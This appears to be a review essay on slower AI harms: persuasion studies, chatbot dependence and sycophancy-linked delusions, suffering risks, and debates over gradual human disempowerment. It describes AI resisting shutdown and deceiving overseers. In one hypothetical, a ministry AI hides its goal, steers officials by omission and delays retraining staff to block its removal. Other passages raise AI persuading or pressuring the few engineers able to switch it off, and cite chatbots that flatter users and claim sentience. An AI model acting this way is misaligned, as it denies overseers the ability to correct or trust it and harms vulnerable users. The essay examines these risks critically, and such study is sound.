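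These are large effects for conversations of about a quarter of an hour, but most of the change in attitudes didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

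An AI that wanted to hold a population to a belief would probably have to keep talking to it. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people get tired of them. Human canvassers would need nearly 12 million hours, or about 5,800 years of full-time work, to give each of 50 million adults one 14-minute conversation. An AI could hold the conversations at the same time, so labour would not be a problem, but it would still need the attention of 50 million people, whereas the people in the experiments were paid volunteers.

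The experiments also didn't test what happens when people hear from rivals, as real audiences do. A voter, for example, may talk to more than one party's AI. The experiments used issues that the debaters expected to argue well, and at most £1 was at stake. Persuading people to hand over their savings, or their power to switch an AI off, could be much harder.

But a superintelligence might need to persuade only the few engineers who could shut it down or the official who could give it access to a power grid, rather than a whole population. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems as possible targets. An AI could also use pressure instead of argument, as an agent did against a software maintainer in 2026. Targeting so few people makes persuasion a plausible way to gain power, but it would do little psychological harm to anyone else.

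The experiments show that AI can be persuasive in one conversation, but they provide no evidence that it could cause widespread and lasting harm. Such harm would require more, such as an AI that controlled nearly every source people could use to check what it told them. A generation that grew up with such an AI might never learn to compare sources.

### Dependence on chatbots

An AI could also harm people by being pleasant and useful. People come to rely on it, spend less time with one another and practise their skills less, and after a while they can't easily stop using it.

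Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial of the emotional effects, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted one chatbot's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned people to them. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 talked to theirs only once.

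At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more eager to have AI companions in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. Over the month, 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or one more for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

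Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some people off. An AI trying to make people depend on it therefore couldn't just be as affectionate as possible, although a capable one could probably learn how much warmth to show.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The heaviest users ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than lighter users, even after adjusting for where they started. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one.

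Both trials concentrated on feelings, social life and beliefs, so they offer little evidence about loss of skill. That harm could arise if, for example, AI took over bridge design and universities stopped training bridge engineers. If careers last 40 years and engineers' ages are evenly spread, a quarter would have retired after ten years and all of them after 40. People could still relearn the skill from books and old drawings, but not quickly. If the AI then made a dangerous mistake, people might not notice, and what began as a convenience could become a loss of control. Anyone claiming that the loss of skill would be permanent would have to explain why people couldn't start training engineers again.

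### Chatbots and delusions

A few people have come to hold bizarre beliefs during long conversations with chatbots, for example that the chatbot is conscious or that they have made a great discovery. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot that tends to flatter and make things up.

Flattery can mislead even someone who reasons carefully. Suppose a man gives his new theory of physics a 1% chance of being right. He assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to praise a correct theory as a wrong one, so he doubles the odds each time it praises his. After ten rounds of praise, the odds have gone from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour, and he is 91% sure. But if the chatbot would have praised any theory, its praise is not evidence, and he should still give the theory a 1% chance.

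*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a flattering chatbot can lead even an ideal reasoner into false beliefs. In the model, restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still mislead by selecting only the true statements that support one side.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a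 third of cases. Because the researchers sought out people who had been harmed, these figures can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at a medical centre in Tennessee and found 28 (0.013%) whose use of a chatbot had worsened their psychosis. The chatbot appeared to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of these cases, and seemed to set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. The true number could be higher, because clinicians may not have asked other patients about chatbots.

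According to *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, OpenAI's figures suggest that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. But the figure doesn't separate people whom the chatbot harmed from those who would have been ill anyway.

It is also hard to tell whether the chatbot use or the mental health problem comes first. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed about a thousand Americans aged 18 to 25. Among those who had used chatbots, 22% of those at elevated risk of psychosis used them several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. The chatbots might have raised their risk, or people with troubling thoughts might have looked for someone to talk to. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review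 for psychiatrists, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed that radios and televisions were sending them messages, though it accepts that chatbots differ because they can answer.

### What chatbot studies can show about superintelligence

Developers presumably didn't intend their chatbots to reinforce delusions, so when a chatbot does make someone worse, it is a small-scale case of misalignment. It fits goal misspecification, since training rewards answers that people like. Kirk and colleagues note that developers usually collect people's preferences from single conversations, when a warm chatbot seems most appealing.

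A more capable AI would not necessarily do more harm of this kind, since greater ability might also help it notice that someone is unwell. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-5.2 Instant challenged delusional ideas more often than the older GPT-4o. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversations based on the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals.

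The studies are even less informative about an AI that set out to damage people's minds. Such an AI could learn each person's weaknesses and adapt to them over years, whereas the trials lasted a month and the researchers took care to protect participants. No ethical experiment could test such an attack directly. The known cases of delusion also seem to be rare and often involve people who were already vulnerable, so they are not enough to show that an AI could damage most people's minds.

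### Loss of purpose

An AI that did all the work could also harm people by taking away the routine, status and sense of being needed that work gives them. Some might withdraw from other people, and their children might grow up without learning how to build a life that seemed worthwhile. Even an AI that wasn't hostile could cause this harm if its goal covered only keeping people safe and fed. An AI whose goal was human flourishing might also misjudge what people need, but that would be a failure of judgement rather than misalignment.

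People often cite an experiment with mice as a warning. In 1968 the American researcher John Calhoun put four pairs of mice in an enclosure with plenty of food and water and no predators. The colony grew to about 2,200 in roughly a year and a half. By then, mothers were neglecting their young, some mice were fighting constantly, and others had withdrawn and did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. The mice stopped breeding and the colony died out.

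The mice in Calhoun's experiment had plenty of food from the first day, and they bred quickly for over a year as the colony became more crowded. Calhoun put much of the blame for its later decline on crowding, because young mice couldn't find a place in a society where older ones held every position. If he was right, the experiment is weak support for the moral usually drawn from it, that a life without struggle destroys the will to live, and we can learn little from it about a world with enough space and no work.

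The enclosure differed from a human society in other ways. The mice couldn't leave or change the rules they lived by, and all of them descended from eight animals, so inbreeding may have played a part. People can invent new roles when old ones disappear, and they often enjoy activities that machines do better. For example, millions of people still play chess, even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

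Evidence from humans would be more useful, but it is hard to interpret. Unemployed people lose income and social standing as well as work, so their unhappiness doesn't show how people would feel if nobody had to work and everyone was comfortable. Retirement is a closer comparison, although most retired people can look back on a career and still live among people who need their help.

The analogy therefore gives little support to the claim that people would despair. The claim that they could never recover needs a separate argument. If people noticed that idleness was making them miserable, they could reserve some work for themselves, unless they had already lost control over the AI systems doing it. Losing their sense of purpose might make people more likely to lose that control, because those who have stopped caring about public life are less likely to defend their place in it.

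### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that some futures would be worse than extinction, which most discussions of AI risk treat as the worst outcome. They start from the common belief that some fates, such as long torture with no hope of rescue, are worse than death, and apply the same idea to civilizations.

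They illustrate this with a simple score: +1 for a mostly happy life, −1 for a mostly unhappy one, and 0 for no life at all. Extinction leaves nobody alive and scores 0. A world with four billion happy people and six billion unhappy ones would score −2 billion, so by this measure it would be worse than an empty one. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of bad outcome:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, part of a huge population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history put together.
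- In a net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber them over the whole of history, including the future.

In a very large population, even rare suffering could affect a huge number of minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that the energy of a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, most of which would presumably run on computers. If only one in a million were in agony, that would be 10¹⁹ minds, about 100 million times the number of humans who have ever lived. People disagree about how bad such a future would be if all the other minds were happy. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept it, but someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not.

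An AI could cause suffering as a by-product of pursuing its goals. Pain helps animals avoid damage and learn from mistakes, so a superintelligence might build worker robots or programs that feel pain if this was the most efficient way to make them work well. If it was indifferent to suffering, it would have no reason to look for a design that suffered less. It might also simulate human beings in enough detail for them to be conscious, experiment on them to study their psychology, and then delete them. Or it might create suffering minds to blackmail an opponent that cared about them.

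A nearly right goal could be more dangerous than a completely wrong one. An AI that wanted only to build power stations might have no use for conscious minds, while one with almost human values might fill the galaxy with them and get one important detail wrong. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from such people might preserve pain it could easily prevent. A small error might even reverse an AI's goal, so that it made the world as bad as possible by human standards. One proposed safeguard is never to give an AI a complete description of what people value, so that its goal, if reversed, wouldn't describe the worst possible world.

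Several steps in the argument are speculative. Nobody knows whether a computer program can suffer, and Sotala and Gloor call this a central unresolved problem. If suffering requires a brain, or a very particular kind of program, an AI would be much less likely to create it by accident. Pain might also be a poor way to control a machine. Evolution had to build on existing animals, but a superintelligence could perhaps design a warning signal that nobody feels. The largest numbers also depend on the AI spreading into space and creating minds there. Sotala and Gloor claim that suffering risks are about as probable as extinction, but they support this by describing ways suffering might arise, without estimating how likely any of them is.

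One objection is that people are usually cruel because it is convenient, so better technology could reduce suffering. For example, factory farms exist because they produce meat cheaply, and they might disappear if growing meat from cells became cheaper. This gives some hope for a future that people control, but an AI would stop causing suffering for this reason only if a painless method suited its own goals better.

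The researcher Carl Shulman also objects that advanced civilizations might deliberately create minds that feel as much pleasure as possible for the energy they use. If pleasure takes no more energy to produce than pain, even a slight preference for kindness could lead to more happiness than suffering overall. That would make a net suffering outcome less likely, if somebody with such a preference still controlled enough resources. It wouldn't rule out an astronomical suffering outcome, because a future with more happiness than suffering could still contain more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

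## Damage to culture and politics

AI could also damage culture and politics in ways that no study of individual minds would detect. People might be healthy and fairly content but have no say in what their government does or what their children learn. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how this could happen. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tried to take it from them.

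Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Even a dictator who ignores every petition has to feed his army. They think this need may protect people more than votes do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI could fill all these roles, the need would disappear. Deliberate influence would weaken too, because people can't strike without jobs or boycott shops without money to spend.

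### An economy that needs few workers

In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most production still depends on people's work, and most sales depend on what people can afford.

Kulveit and colleagues project that AI could eventually do nearly all of this work. Firms would have good reasons to let it, since they could copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and avoid rules such as the minimum wage. A firm that required human approval for every decision would be slower than its competitors. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to vanish, which would increase dependence on AI. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to other work, so history doesn't show what happens when no other work is left.

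In one simple model, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. Rising wages would therefore not prove that workers were safe.

The table shows how automation could affect a government's income. Apart from labour's 60% share today, the figures are invented. In this example, the government taxes wages at 30% and all other income at 20%.

| | Today | After automation |
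|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 300 |
| Paid to workers | 60 | 15 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax from other income | 8 | 57 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 7% |

This government collects more than twice as much tax as before, but hardly any of it comes from workers, so it depends on the owners of the machines instead.

### A culture that machines make and spread

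Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and works of art as things that compete to be copied. Harmful ideas can spread, but so far they have depended on people to spread them, which has limited the damage. For example, the Shakers, an American religious community, required members to be celibate. They attracted several thousand followers in the 19th century but, without children, have almost died out.

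Suppose a message spreads through short videos, urging people to give up work, friends and children and live in a virtual world. The table shows what happens to this message in a culture where machines do most of the work.

| Step | What people can already observe | What the argument projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems produce thousands of versions of the message | People use AI to make songs, pictures, stories and essays, partly because it is cheap | AI makes most of what people read and watch |
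| A recommendation program promotes the versions that hold attention longest | Platforms test content in this way, and human creators adapt their work to it | The programs become far better at exploiting people's weaknesses |
| AI companions repeat the message, and new AI systems learn it | Some people describe chatbots as close friends, and AI-made text finds its way into training data | AI takes part in most of the conversations that shape people's views |
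| The message survives even after it has ruined its followers | Kulveit and colleagues cite no case | AI systems keep a culture going without human support |

The best real example concerns the third step. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data for later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this did little harm. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public text. But people spread that text because they found it funny or disturbing, so the case is not evidence that a pattern could last without human interest.

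The shift could begin while people still do much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. A newspaper whose reporters let an assistant choose the angle of each story might publish faster than its rivals. If readers preferred faster news, the assistant's choices would spread through the press, even if most reporters would have chosen different angles themselves.

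To judge whether AI is narrowing culture, an analyst has to measure more than the number of works. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists produce more elaborate work than ever with modern tools but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. One measure that would reveal such a change is the effective number of styles, which ecologists use in a similar form for species:

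N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

Here each p is one style's share of the time people spend reading, watching or listening. If ten styles each have 10%, N is 10. If one style grows to 70% and the other nine share the rest equally, N falls to about 2, although all ten styles still exist.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of popular content made by humans and how culture passes from person to person, but they report no measurements of either. They therefore explain how AI might reduce cultural variety without showing that it has. Even a measured fall in variety would not by itself show that people were losing power, because radio and television also made culture more uniform and did not leave people powerless.

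### A state that doesn't need its citizens

The political part of the argument has more historical support. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed their taxes, labour and military service. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in public education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Many other things changed in those years, so the move to democracy can't be attributed to schooling alone.

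After automation, the government in the tax example might want to close half the country's schools because it no longer needs many educated workers. If parents called a general strike, the trains would keep running and tax revenue would hardly fall. If they filled the main square, human police officers might refuse to clear it because their own children attend those schools, but automated officers would clear it. The parents could still vote the government out. But the new ministers would rely on AI systems to interpret the law and draft any changes, and few people would understand the results well enough to challenge them.

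AI systems already help draft contracts and analyse legal documents, and governments use them for surveillance. Automated forces large enough to replace an army and laws too complex for humans to follow are still projections.

The closest real cases are rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources instead of from taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments listen less to people whose taxes they don't need. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, goes further, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which uses its oil income to provide citizens with free schools and hospitals while giving them little political power. Norway also complicates the argument, because it earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. But it was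 a democracy before it found the oil, so strong institutions may survive if they exist before the money arrives. That supports the advice in *Position* to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to care about citizens.

Even rentier states need human soldiers and officials. In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak worries about AI officials who would never leak a document, report a crime or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. He also notes that the executive branch is adopting AI faster than the courts and legislature, which are supposed to check the executive. But he doesn't think a working democracy could have a permanent underclass, because voters in economic pain would force the government to help them.

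*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a mathematical theory of why capitalism survives its crises, shows how the threat of revolt can protect people even if they never carry it out. In the model, an elite decides how much wealth to share, and everyone else decides whether to revolt. The elite shares just enough to make a revolt not worth the trouble. A simplified version, which is not the paper's own equation, gives the smallest payment per person that keeps the peace:

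T = pV − c

Here p is the chance that a revolt succeeds, V is what each person would gain if it did, and c is what each person would lose by taking part. Suppose V is $50,000 and c is $3,000. If p is 30%, the elite has to pay each person $12,000. If automated policing cuts p to 10%, the payment falls to $2,000, and at 6% it falls to zero.

As the paper acknowledges, its model can't explain real uprisings, because nobody in it ever revolts. The model also assumes that the elite shares only out of fear. A commenter on Kulveit's follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, asked why modern economies already support so many people who don't work. Another replied that people who work care about relatives who don't. An AI-run state might lack that motive, but a human elite would probably keep some of it.

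### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to make up for the failure of another only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the state for money, but the state would no longer need their taxes. If the state also controlled AI-made media to protect its citizens, it would gain power over what they knew about the government. Companies that profit from automation could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. The "shell games" in the title of the follow-up post are arguments in which each specialist assumes that some other part of society will solve the problem.

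The same connections can also help people, as when workers who lose their jobs elect a government that may restore their income. The paper gives good reasons to think that institutions won't protect people automatically, but it doesn't show that the harmful influences would outweigh the helpful ones.

Reinforcement doesn't always lead to collapse either. Suppose that every 1% of economic influence people lose costs them b% of their political influence, and every 1% of political influence they lose costs them another c% of their economic influence. As long as b × c is less than 1, the original economic loss grows to a fixed multiple of its size:

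total loss = first loss × 1 / (1 − bc)

If b and c are both 0.5, the loss grows by a third. If both are 0.9, it grows to more than five times its original size, and if both are 1 or more, the loss continues until nothing is left. The claim that society would drift all the way to permanent disempowerment therefore depends on the strength of these links, which Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate.

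### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The strongest objections appear in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post by the researcher Tom Davidson. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that the income would then go to the machines' human owners, and that AI systems could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. He concludes that economic power would become concentrated among a few people, but that humanity as a whole wouldn't lose it.

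Kulveit replied in a comment on the post that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, so the argument assumes the state will keep serving them. He also doubted that formal power would remain real power. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say over how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters fought and executed Charles I, and later kings gave way partly for fear of the same fate. The example shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

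Davidson made a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most culture, but people with money would still choose what to consume. Those who chose badly would visibly suffer, and others would copy people who were doing well. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want, and that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence some of the very rich. This is a good reason to doubt that wealth guarantees cultural influence. But, as Davidson replied, people would still own the AI systems that produced the culture.

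Davidson and Kulveit disagree most about whether leaders would lose power. Davidson can't see why the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would let this happen if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Kulveit thinks the AI systems inside a government would serve the institution, and the person nominally in charge would just approve their decisions. He thinks that if the systems served a president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and citizens and officials would fight it. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't notice that the systems were serving something else and change the systems' goals.

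Davidson then tried to make the best case for the theory himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. In this scenario, the AI systems don't seek power, but they use over 99% of the resources they manage for things of no value to people. People accept this because an owner who refuses falls behind, and they adopt beliefs that excuse it, such as the idea that AI systems deserve to follow their own preferences. Companies sell assistants that flatter their users instead of warning them. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

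That is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but a weaker one to the claim that politics would suffer. If a few hundred owners controlled everything, billions of other people would still have lost their political voice.

Davidson also argues that a slow process gives people time to study it and respond, with millions of AI researchers to help them improve alignment. This seems right for the early stages. Later, people would need courts, elections and a free press in order to respond, but according to the theory, those institutions would weaken.

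### How a single AI could take the same power

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did what its developers intended. A takeover by a misaligned system, by contrast, requires an AI that seeks power, hides that goal and outwits the people who try to stop it. A perfect test for hidden goals would prevent such a takeover, but it would not stop firms from replacing their workers with AI.

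Lists use the same words for gradual loss of control and for a takeover because they name the result but not the cause. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts excessive dependence on automation, the deliberate release of a powerful AI and runaway AI research under one heading, "Loss of Control". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarizes gradual loss of control in three steps: AI gains general capabilities, it displaces human labour, and people lose their autonomy. A list entry that recorded only the last step would describe a takeover equally well.

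A takeover through politics might begin with a pensions ministry adopting an AI system that has a hidden goal of expanding its own control. The system would first need influence over officials. If it wrote the minister's daily briefings, it could steer her without lying by leaving out options that conflict with its goal. Most of AI's persuasive effect in the experiments described earlier faded within months, but daily briefings would let the system keep renewing its influence. It would still have to compete with her other advisers, the opposition and journalists.

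Next, the ministry becomes dependent on the system, which works so well that the ministry stops replacing staff who retire. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how such dependence can deepen as an organisation needs more AI to keep up with the pace AI sets, and its people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Many organisations already can't work without their computers, but so far those computers mostly carry out decisions people have made.

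Finally, parliament finds out and votes to remove the system. It has the legal right to do so, but the system's authority has become very difficult to withdraw because ten million pensioners would go unpaid. The system can also exaggerate the danger of removing it, delay the training of new staff, and offer a struggling government a popular increase in pensions.

If the system controlled only one ministry, the government could still pay every pensioner a flat sum for six months while it hired people to rebuild the office. To make its authority permanent, the system would have to gain a similar position in the treasury, police, army and courts before anyone acted, or persuade the AI systems already there to cooperate. This is the hardest step to explain, and evidence that one office depends on software doesn't help much to explain it.

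Gradual disempowerment could make a takeover easier. Bales argues that if AI systems already made most of society's important decisions, they could seize control with less ability and less willingness to take risks than a takeover would require today. A list that separates the two mechanisms should therefore also record this link.

### Whether a regime or its values could become permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki use one quantity, from 0 to 1, for how much effective influence people have now, and another that is low when people are likely to lose their influence permanently. A country under emergency rule during a war might score low on the first and high on the second, because its people expect to get their rights back. The reverse might be true of a democracy about to close its last office able to work without AI.

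Oppressive regimes have often ended because a ruler died, soldiers refused to shoot, the economy failed or another country intervened. AI could make several of these less likely, because an AI ruler wouldn't grow old, automated soldiers wouldn't refuse to shoot, and an automated economy wouldn't need willing workers. Bales adds that surveillance and autonomous weapons could give human autocrats the same advantages. Foreign rivals would still be a threat, so a regime could be sure of lasting only if it dominated the world or every major power had a similar regime.

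Values could also become fixed through the AI systems themselves. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that early choices about training data and rules can leave traces in later models. He mentions reports that some Chinese models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions. If each generation of models helped train the next, and schools relied on them, a rule that one government chose in 2026 might still shape what pupils learned long after that government had gone.

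His historical example, the width of railway tracks, is less alarming. In 1846 the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over which width to use. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width to replace more than twenty others. That width has lasted, but adopting it meant reversing many earlier choices. Choices like this can usually be reversed, though doing so is expensive. Values would be permanently fixed only if nobody was ever both willing and able to do what changing them required.

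Davidson doubts that culture would change radically enough to disempower everyone, partly because big changes often happen when an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. But longer lives might also help bad values survive once they had taken hold.

### Many moderate harms at once

Gradual disempowerment has one main cause, the replacement of people, while Bales's polycrisis model starts with many. Besides the harms already mentioned, he discusses surveillance, accidents and unemployment.

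The model depends on the claim that these harms make one another much worse. Bales argues that some of them weaken society's ability to deal with any problem, which makes all the others more damaging, rather than going through the harms in pairs. The table lists the four ways he thinks this could happen and the information an analyst would still need.

| What weakens society | How Bales explains it | What is missing |
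|---|---|---|
| A broken social contract | Inequality leaves many people unable to join the elite, and they try to overthrow it with popular support | How much inequality AI adds, and how much a country can bear |
| Exhausted institutions | Repeated attacks and accidents use up money, staff and public patience | How many crises institutions can handle at once |
| Inaction by the elite | The rich buy protection, so they notice less harm and have less reason to act | Which harms money can't keep out |
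| Poor shared knowledge | False beliefs and distrust stop people from agreeing on what is wrong | How much agreement a government needs before it can act |

Bales gives a cause and a direction for each interaction but doesn't say how strong it is. Exhausted institutions are the easiest case to make precise. Suppose a government can investigate 100 serious incidents a month. It could handle 70 cyberattacks or 60 terrorist plots alone, but if both happened in the same month, 30 incidents would get no attention. Bales's real example is the Covid pandemic in Britain, which at its peaks left the health system with little spare capacity.

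Some interactions would reduce harm. For example, a spectacular accident might lead to strict regulation that also prevented cyberattacks. Bales mentions this possibility but sets it aside because he wants to explore how things could go very wrong. His model therefore can't show whether the interactions would do more harm than good.

He sees three speculative routes from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe. A few people or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. AI systems could end up making most important decisions, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Or AI systems could seize control from a society too divided to resist. As part of the second route, he includes a form of goal misspecification in which AI systems pursue economic output at the expense of human wellbeing because output is easier to measure.

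The first route seems to contradict the rest of the model, because a weak state can't also be all-powerful. Bales suggests in a footnote that the weakness might come first and allow a coup, after which the new rulers could use AI to build a much stronger state. This roughly resolves the contradiction, but it relies on an extra event that the four interactions don't explain. Barak's "hot mess" scenario is a more concrete story in which each crisis also leads to the next, but it stops when one side is tempted to strike first. Both accounts explain how one crisis leads to the next more clearly than why nobody could recover.

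### Resistance and measurement

Jedlička finds that gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's similar theory of accumulating harms include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow them down, an objection that applies to all these slow disasters. He thinks people who lose their jobs and rights would organise, strike, sabotage machines or start political movements. A rival group whose income depended on AI would probably defend it. This could lead to open conflict well before people had lost their power, and expecting to lose it could be enough to start the conflict.

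Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the rural riots of the 1830s, when workers destroyed threshing machines. These revolts are evidence that people resist, but he admits that their direct effects were often short-lived. His modern examples include American screenwriters, whose union contested the use of AI in 2023. He suggests that today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites.

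Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted police to predict and prevent protest. Protesters would still have a chance if people lost their economic value before governments automated their police, but if the police were automated first, resistance might fail even if nearly everyone supported it.

Jedlička also doubts that the change would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and China's government keeps tighter control of AI, so countries could follow very different paths. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that held back would become weaker than those that didn't. Even if that is true, it might not force every country to follow, since rich countries today keep expensive welfare systems despite competition from poorer ones.

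Better measurements would help settle these disputes. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the number of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would measure how much work people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within the armed forces.

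A test of control might be more useful than another count of the tasks AI performs. A ministry could switch off its AI systems for a week each year, under safe conditions, and record which services its staff could still provide. If the number of services fell every year, the ministry would have evidence that it was losing the ability to stop relying on AI, whether or not its systems were misaligned.

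## Asking experts how likely each harm is

Nobody has measurements for most of the harms on these lists, so researchers often ask experts for their judgement. In some surveys, respondents estimate how likely a harm is; in others, they suppose that a catastrophe has already happened and say which scenario probably caused it. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is the first kind of answer, and comparing it with the second kind can badly mislead readers.

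### Probabilities and shares

The answer to "how likely?" is a probability. The answer to "which scenario?" is a share, and the shares of all the scenarios have to add up to 100%. To turn a share into a probability, an analyst also needs the probability that any catastrophe happens:

P(scenario) = share of the scenario × P(catastrophe)

Suppose two researchers both assign a hostile superintelligence 20% of the total probability of an AI catastrophe. If one puts that total at 1% and the other at 50%, their probabilities for the hostile superintelligence scenario are 0.2% and 10%. They gave the same answer, but one thinks the scenario is fifty times as likely as the other does.

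A harm's share of the total risk can also change when its probability doesn't. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI takeover at 6%, of a war caused by AI at 2%, and of all other AI catastrophes at 2%. War then makes up 20% of the total. If a breakthrough in alignment cuts the chance of a takeover to 1%, war's share doubles to 40%, though its probability is still 2%.

Working backwards from probabilities to shares is just as risky, because if a survey asks about overlapping harms, one disaster can count towards several of them.

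### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm. It was a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

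The 24 risks are the subdomains of the MIT database. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. A table described each level for ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, environmental damage, democratic norms and privacy.

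The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

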